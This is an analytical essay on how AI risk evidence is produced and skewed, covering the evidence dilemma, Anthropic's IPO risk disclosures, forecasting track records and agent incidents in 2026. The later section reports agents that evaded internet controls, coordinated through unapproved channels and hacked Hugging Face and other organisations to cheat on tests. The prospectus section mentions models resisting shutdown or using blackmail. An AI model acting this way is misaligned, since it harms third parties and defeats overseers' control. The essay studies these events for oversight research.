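Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments will rarely get evidence as good as the novice trial's about the latest models before newer ones come out. Developers released two new models during the trial's eight weeks, and the results came out six months after it ended.

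One side of the dispute wants strong evidence before strong measures. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". All 17 returned to the subject in 2025, with three others, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to dangers that already exist. The novice trial does this by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet.

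There is a good case for this standard. A ban aimed at the wrong danger costs money, uses up political support and may be hard to repeal. Without some standard of proof, the policies that pass will often be those backed by the most frightening stories.

Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is already biased, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the same risks researchers neglect. Researchers find it easier to measure a model's openly prejudiced statements than subtle prejudice in its associations, and easier to study harms that have happened before. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that other developers could have learned from.

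Casper and colleagues also warn that industries facing regulation have used demands for more evidence to delay it. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to ask who is calling for more research and how much evidence they would accept as enough. It does not show that every such call is insincere, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who makes one as part of the same group.

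Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less. They list 15 aims for process rules, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

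Put this way, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policies, and they also call for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues complain that these proposals give regulators no particular role and set goals too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. The main remaining disagreement is whether the law should require developers to produce the evidence.

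California has moved towards basing its AI rules on evidence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and insisted that rules be based on "empirical evidence and science". The following June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they had worked on with Newsom. By the end of September, the state had passed SB 53, which mostly regulates process through duties to publish and report.

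Process rules would not automatically correct the imbalance in what reports cover. Most of the 15 aims concern what developers document about their own models, so they would mainly add evidence about the scenarios that already have the most. Two of the aims would help with the neglected scenarios. Reports on computing power would show who controls the resources to build the most capable systems, and monitoring after release could detect changes that are too slow, or spread across too many systems, to show up in a laboratory test.

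## What incentives lead reports to stress or play down extreme outcomes?

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its first public sale of shares, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

An Associated Press report in Mint counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page document, or 28%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors when it listed in June. Its document was 277 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, so risk factors took up 14% of it.

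The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of danger, because its 93 pages also cover opposition to data centres, the loss of key staff and dependence on a few large customers. Long lists are common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter explains in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But some entries are unusual. Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down, or use blackmail to stay in operation. It also doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

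### Why the law rewards a long list

A company has to disclose material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even an unlikely disaster can be material if it is large enough. Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving a material fact out of its registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

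Adding a risk to the list costs a company far less than a judgment for leaving it out could. Suppose a paragraph costs $20,000 in lawyers' time and omitting it could lead to a $1 billion judgment. The paragraph is worth adding if the chance of that judgment is above 1 in 50,000. Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company considers it likely.

The law does not require a company to give a probability for each risk, and the company has good reason not to volunteer one. If it wrote "0.1%" and a court later found internal messages that mentioned 5%, the published figure would help people suing the company.

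Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who review drafts in private, may also ask a company to say more about its risks, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. Comparing the drafts could show which warnings it added late, but not whether the regulator had asked for them.

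Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why Anthropic mentioned human extinction, since no one would survive to sue. But shareholders could sue after a smaller disaster, and omitting existential risk would have been hard to defend when Anthropic's leaders had warned about it publicly for years.

Before the filing, The State of AI, a news site, predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger to humanity as a risk of legal liability, regulation and damage to its reputation, because risk factors exist to warn people about losing money. The filing largely did this. For example, Anthropic warns that AI could advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models, and names harm to its business as the consequence.

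### Do Anthropic's statements contradict one another?

In August, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its models "low". In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment work, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Amodei had given an estimate of 25% a year earlier.

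| Statement | Whose AI | Outcome | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, October 2026 | Advanced AI in general, if safeguards are insufficient | Catastrophic or existential risk | None given | None given |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic's models, with its safeguards | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | The situation on 15 July 2026 | "Low" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Any developer's | Death of all humans | A decade | Above 10% |
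| Amodei, September 2025 | Any developer's | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

These statements can all be true. Suppose five developers each create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every six months. If those chances are independent, the total risk over ten years is about 9.5%. Anthropic could reasonably call its own 0.1% "low" while a member of its staff gave a figure close to 10% for the decade. If the risk grows as models improve, each developer's current risk could be even lower than 0.1% for the same ten-year total.

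The statements don't necessarily conflict, because nothing Hubinger wrote implies that most of his 10% came from models Anthropic was already running. But people who read only the "low" rating won't learn that the head of the company's alignment work expects much greater danger later. Readers also can't tell from the prospectus alone whether "existential" refers to a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

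OpenAI's prospectus would make a useful comparison, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has filed one publicly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) said that OpenAI would probably have made its filing public by the time Anthropic set its share price. Law firms were working on OpenAI's listing in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), but Anthropic listed first, on 19 November.

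### Does danger sell?

It is much easier to show that a company has an incentive than to show that the incentive changed what it published. Suppose a team makes five judgement calls in a risk estimate and each time chooses a defensible option that lowers the result by a fifth. The final estimate will be about a third of what it would otherwise have been, even though the team has written nothing false. Incentives can also raise an estimate in this way.

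Anthropic is often accused of exaggerating AI's risks. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley think Amodei does this to help the company's reputation and business. The reasoning is that a product powerful enough to threaten civilisation must also be very valuable. Amodei replied that his concerns are genuine, and that people can check some of his claims now but will have to wait to check others. Even if he is sincere, Anthropic could still benefit commercially from stressing the risks.

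Anthropic benefits when investors believe its models are powerful. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, it told them that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this a "virtuous cycle". The risk factors list the same feedback as a threat to oversight. The company presents the speed as an advantage and the danger as a drawback, which suggests that danger is not its main selling point.

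In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He says it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. This counts against the claim that Anthropic exaggerates danger to attract investors, because it would then have emphasised extinction in the prospectus too.

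Ordinary business results also explain much of investors' enthusiasm. Anthropic's revenue rose almost 14-fold in a year, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its valuation rose about eightfold, from $183 billion in November 2025 to $1.5 trillion at the listing. Talk of danger may still have helped somewhat, but there is no good evidence that wanting investment made Anthropic's risk reports more alarming.

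### Rules that burden rivals

A company can also gain from fear of AI if that fear leads to rules its rivals struggle to meet. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture regulators and harm start-ups, according to Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic CEO refutes 'inaccurate claims' from Trump's AI czar David Sacks* (2025). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejected Sacks's claims about the company's policy positions.

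A fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. If a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting smaller companies.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of working against strong rules. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, says Anthropic would not support California's 2024 bill until legislators removed important provisions. Both groups of critics could be right if Anthropic wants rules that it could easily meet and others could not. But lobbying for or against a bill doesn't show that the company misstated a risk.

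It is more informative to look at how much a proposed rule would hold back the company that proposes it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. He also wanted the government to be able to halt the development of a model that is too powerful to contain easily. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, so a waiting period could slow Anthropic at least as much as its competitors.

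That counts against the simplest version of Sacks's accusation, but it doesn't prove that Amodei is acting against the company's interests. A rule that applied to all AI developers would let Anthropic slow down without falling behind competitors. He also backed export restrictions that would mostly hurt Nvidia and Chinese AI developers.

### Lawsuits, customers and bad publicity

Anthropic also has strong reasons to sound reassuring. It warns investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. A company that says more about such dangers may encourage the same reaction.

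Public warnings can also be used against a company in court, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that its executives should say less. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI. The groups quoted warnings by leading figures at all five companies, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. The lawsuit did not stop Amodei from publishing another long warning less than three weeks later, but it may have affected statements that lawyers review more closely.

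Companies can be penalized under securities law for failing to disclose a risk, but opponents can use frank disclosures against them in this kind of lawsuit. A general warning without a number is a sensible response, because the company informs investors of the danger while giving opponents little to quote about how large it thinks the danger is. This could explain the style Mowshowitz noticed, but so could the ordinary habits of lawyers, who write most prospectuses in much the same way.

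The evidence about the timing of disclosures is firmer. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber abilities. It did so after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the matter, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The sequence suggests that outside pressure affected when the public found out. It doesn't show why Google said nothing for four months, since the company might have been slow to notice the break-ins or still investigating them.

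Information about spending is also incomplete. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, Anthropic wrote that it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety. It said separately that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. An investor can't tell from one week whether that share is typical, or whether it falls when a rival is about to release a model.

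### The cost of declaring a threshold reached

A company's own safety policy can discourage honest reporting. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached a higher capability threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic justified its new policy in February 2026 by acknowledging that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

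A later version of the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that relying on this clause would also have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot.

Anthropic admitted that it had the incentive but did not admit to making a false assessment. It took costly precautions for Claude Opus 4 under the old policy, which suggests that it did not act on the incentive in that case.

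Events after the policy changed are at least suggestive. For automated AI research, the old policy required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new policy only requires it to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which it says are not hard commitments. In the 2 November version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the new threshold. Eight days later, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report.

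One would expect this if Anthropic became more willing to declare the threshold reached once doing so was less burdensome. But by then AI had also sped up Anthropic's research, METR published its estimate of a doubling in the same month, and investors could have sued over an outdated statement. Any one of these could be enough to explain it.

If a company has to do less after declaring that its model has a dangerous ability, it has less reason to hide that ability, but the declaration also brings less protection. One alternative is to keep the requirements and let someone outside the company decide whether the model has reached the threshold that triggers them.

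### Competition and time for review

Careful assessment takes time, and a company that takes longer than its rivals may lose customers. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, to improve safeguards, in the first stage of training a new model. He called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had already warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Its willingness to accept a six-week delay shows that competition doesn't determine every decision. But it had just raised $81 billion, and a company with less money might find such a delay harder to accept.

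Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, after falling the week before. One day's trading can't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it doesn't support the idea that they automatically punish caution.

Nobody has shown that a particular risk report was less accurate because a competitor was close behind. The best evidence would be internal records showing that managers cancelled tests that staff wanted to run in order to meet a release date, but outsiders rarely see such records.

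### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It had more than 1,000 signatories by the centre's next newsletter. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

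Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include researchers who want to slow AI down and accelerationists who want companies to build it as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to share a bias about how dangerous AI is. They could still share an interest in limiting Anthropic's influence, and some founded their own AI companies. Gary Marcus and the three people who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* all signed, which is relevant to what they write about the company.

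Some of these charges are stronger than others. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, but the signatories' claim that it "quietly" weakened its pledges describes the February change poorly. The company explained its reasons, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, called the move away from pausing the biggest change. "Quietly" better describes how Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, since it gave no explanation.

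Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the signatories' statement is an accusation about conduct, not a technical test of Anthropic's models. The signatories don't define a safe AI company or claim that any competitor is one, so readers can't use their conclusion to compare developers.

Mint's article about the statement quotes no reply from Anthropic. A week later, Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI, but he was responding to an Axios article, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He addressed part of the signatories' concern by writing that limits on self-improvement might be necessary and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own. He did not say where the limit should be.

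### Do the critics have incentives too?

Groups that campaign against AI risk depend on public attention and donations, so alarming claims can help them. The Future of Life Institute writes on its page about the statement that "experts agree" that the rush to self-improving AI will rapidly create systems people can't control. It cites no survey, and Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". The institute also attributes to the signatories a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published text, perhaps because it comes from an earlier draft. The page is inaccurate on both points, but this doesn't show that the need for donations was the cause.

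Safety groups can also have reasons to soften their criticism of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety claims that the company's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety work and that researchers keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs. It gives no figures, and the heads of several safety organisations were willing to sign its statement. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so a group that hopes to receive some of that money has an indirect interest in the company's share price.

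Evaluators such as METR depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and one that publishes harsh findings might lose that access. But METR's criticism of the February section on automated research doesn't suggest that it softened its findings for Anthropic. Anthropic's influence is clearer in its redactions to METR's later report on the speed of progress.

Governments want successful AI industries, and many also fear falling behind other countries. This gives officials a reason to treat warnings as obstacles, as Sacks's accusation illustrates. The clearest case of a government trying to change a scientific text is still Saudi Arabia's objection to the IPCC's wording. No government is known to have done the same with the *International AI Safety Report*.

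Forecasters gain attention from dramatic dates, and a headline is easier to change than the forecast under it. The AI Futures Project's November title, for example, left out "probably". Forecasters known for early dates may also be embarrassed to push them later, and well-known sceptics may be embarrassed to admit that AI has improved.

Some people who reject warnings have money at stake. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei when he called for limits on chip exports to China. Nvidia sells these chips, so there is reason to check Huang's argument carefully. But his company's interest doesn't show that he is wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in regulation shows that its warnings are false.

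### Which remedies would help?

Outside review works best when the company can't choose or silence the reviewer. Anthropic's policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company considers the report significantly redacted. Another outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

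Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can notice evidence that it left out of its report. They may also become friendly with the staff or dependent on the company for their next invitation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. This would make evaluators less dependent on developers if the agency also assigned and paid them. The agency would need protection from political pressure, and the evaluators would need a right to publish their conclusions even when the evidence must stay secret.

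Audits are better at finding false statements of fact than at testing judgement calls. An auditor who compared Anthropic's February report with the company's records might have discovered that its biological weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations. The five judgement calls in the example above would be much harder to fault, because each was defensible. For those, it would help if companies published how the result changes when they make the opposite choice.

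Staff are in the best position to notice when a public report differs from what a company believes. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with most of its employees and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. Hubinger's public estimate suggests that staff have some freedom to speak. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic used to include concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. According to the post, the company dropped them only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

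Legal protection for staff would make such clauses less effective but would not remove the financial reasons to keep quiet. An employee with $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose $500,000 if a disclosure lowered the share price by 10%. A confidential route to a regulator would help, because an official could investigate a complaint before it became public and affected the price.

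## How have earlier warnings and reassurances held up?

An incentive is a reason to check a statement, and the most direct way is to compare it with what happened later. Each case below has a date, a claim specific enough to grade and a known outcome. Some of the claims were too cautious and others too bold. People remember striking mistakes better than dull successes, so these cases aren't a random sample, and counting the mistakes on each side would not show which side is usually wrong.

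A few forecasters keep a full record. Each State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. But they chose and graded their own predictions, and a hit rate doesn't show whether the wrong predictions were too bold or too timid.

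### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, best known for its estimates of human extinction, also included short-term questions. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
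|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, since the same general progress raised every score. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures as if the results were independent gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but it is fairer to count one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones.

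The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 10,000.

The institute's LEAP panel of experts made a similar mistake about AI in late 2025, when it forecast scores on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and that other models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, a model that solves five could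 have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

People who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them early in their careers in AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about a software engineering test (they forecast 88% and the result was 81%) and too pessimistic about Cybench, the set of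 hacking puzzles (62% and 82%).

The mistake about Cybench arose partly because many participants assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway. The group also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

A reader can reasonably suspect that a general expert panel's forecast of an AI test score is too low, but raising the panel's estimate of catastrophe in proportion would be a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

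### Warnings about what people would do with AI

Forecasters have also overestimated how much difference AI would make in practice. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices came out, 77 people forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did.

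The virologists mainly overestimated novices. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, but only 6.6% did. The superforecasters' estimate of 8% was close, but they expected AI to double the success rate. An expert's forecast about AI can therefore be frightening because the expert is wrong about something else, in this case how easily beginners learn laboratory work.

An older and better-known warning concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No great wave of machine-written disinformation followed, and OpenAI's caution can't be the reason, since anyone could download the full model after November.

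OpenAI had described a possible harm without giving a probability, so the outcome doesn't prove the warning wrong. But the warning came several generations of models early. The *International AI Safety Report* did not judge AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes until 2026. A false alarm also does harm, even when the precaution takes little effort, because critics can cite it against the next warning.

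Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, made the same kind of mistake in a 2021 essay about the following five years. He expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Most of his other predictions did well, but he expected two events later than they happened. He predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, and both happened in 2022. Propaganda is harder to extrapolate than a test score because it depends on what people choose to do with a model and on whether anyone believes the result.

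### The pace of AI 2027

Some forecasts of capability were also too bold. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this prediction as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. *AI 2027* is a better test because it contains many specific predictions.

In February, its writers compared the first of these with events. For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality was moving as a share of the pace in the story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall figure at about 65%. The individual results varied a lot:

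- The story had the best score on a software engineering test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind, partly because the writers decided they had overestimated it at the start.
- METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace of one version of the forecast and 66% of another. The second was the version in the original graph, which contained an error.

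The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the writers averaged within each category and then across categories. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. The group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so these figures can't be used to measure any speedup in AI progress since February. They also counted most of the story's mid-2026 section as a miss. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and a leading US company protects itself well against criminal hackers, but neither seemed to have happened.

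Progress at 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* would still be fast. Kokotajlo calculated that it would put the automated coder in mid-2027, and that a 60% pace would put it in early 2028. In August, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research still lagged well behind most of the other measures. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, but its forecasts for 2027 are still unresolved.

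### What agents did in July 2026

In the same February post, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI seemed very strong at helping people hack, but that it was "unclear how good AIs are on their own". The *International AI Safety Report*, published that month, reported no known case of AI carrying out a real attack alone from start to finish. Three sets of incidents soon provided evidence of how well AI could hack on its own.

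The most serious incident was the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, including an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than customers get. Agents running on these models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat by finding answers to the test problems. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

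The agents broke in without any person directing them, which is strong evidence of their ability but weaker evidence that they wished to do harm. Of the test problems they discussed with one another during the attack, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the extra effort did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the events to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments. Anthropic temporarily halted some work and tightened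 its security.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then had its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the actions came from an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that they were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

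These rates depend heavily on the test. The institute's agents went out of bounds in 8% of runs, while Anthropic found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). Most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the model no way to reach a real target, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

The two February statements accurately described the evidence at the time, but anyone who read them as reassurance about the rest of 2026 was proved wrong within six months. A third statement, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, is harder to judge. July's events don't contradict it, because OpenAI regained control, starting to shut the agents down on the day an alert led it to investigate. But the models did get around the controls on them, and serious forms of that behavior were among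 the things the statement was meant to rule out.

### What a quiet year shows

None of these cases tests a warning of mass death. The surveys and forecasting panels give probabilities of catastrophe for periods ending in 2030, 2050 or 2100, and those dates have not passed. By Bayes' rule, each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the higher estimates, although people do count it against them.

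Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe over five years, which is about 0.06% a year. Another gives 10% over five years, or about 2.1% a year. A reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first forecaster expected a quiet year with 99.94% probability and the second with 97.9%, so after one quiet year the reader's belief in the second should be:

0.979 ÷ (0.979 + 0.9994) = 49.5%

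The next table extends this to more years. Its last column replaces the second forecaster with one who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe each year.

| Quiet years | Belief in 10% over five years | Belief in 10% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 37% |
| 20 | 40% | 11% |

Belief in the five-year figure would fall to 5% only after about 144 years without an extreme outcome, and by then the AI systems in question would have changed completely.

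Even this calculation overstates how much we learn from a quiet year, because it spreads the risk evenly over time. The four AI models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned in September gave a median 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. On those figures, about 98% of the risk through 2030 comes after the first year. A forecaster who expects the danger to grow as models improve also expects the early years to be quiet, so quiet early years don't count against that forecast.

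Accuracy scores have the same problem. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always dismissed disasters would have looked skilled on those questions, and would continue to look skilled until a disaster happened.

### When a near miss is informative

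Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can change a belief faster. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that AI companies' containment of their agents was weak. If a breach like July's had a 50% chance of happening within a year under weak containment and a 5% chance under strong containment, the breach should raise that estimate to about 71%. A year without such a breach would lower it only to about 12%.

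This belief is about containment, however, and its relevance to catastrophe depends on whether containment failures and catastrophes share causes. The breach had several causes in common with loss of control. OpenAI's agents evaded technical limits, communicated through unapproved channels and took on one another's goals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Stronger security alone would therefore leave part of the cause in place. But other causes of loss of control were missing. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and nothing suggests that they had a lasting aim that would have led them to resist being shut down.

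July's events are much less informative about biological weapons. Making one requires materials and practical skill, and an agent's success in breaking into a computer shows little about either.

Slow detection is the shared cause that deserves the most attention. OpenAI's agents regained internet access by 8 July, but the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. If the OECD's dates are right, Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. These delays did little damage because the agents were not trying to do much, but agents with a more dangerous aim would have had the same amount of time.

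Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier internal warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. They fixed the problem they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out within days. The independent analysis that OpenAI requested from METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

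A near miss can also reduce later risk if people respond to it. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", restricted its agents' internet access further and put more computing power into monitoring. If those measures work, projecting July's rate of incidents forward would overstate the danger, but OpenAI's first repair in July is a reason not to assume they will work.

### Who changed their wording

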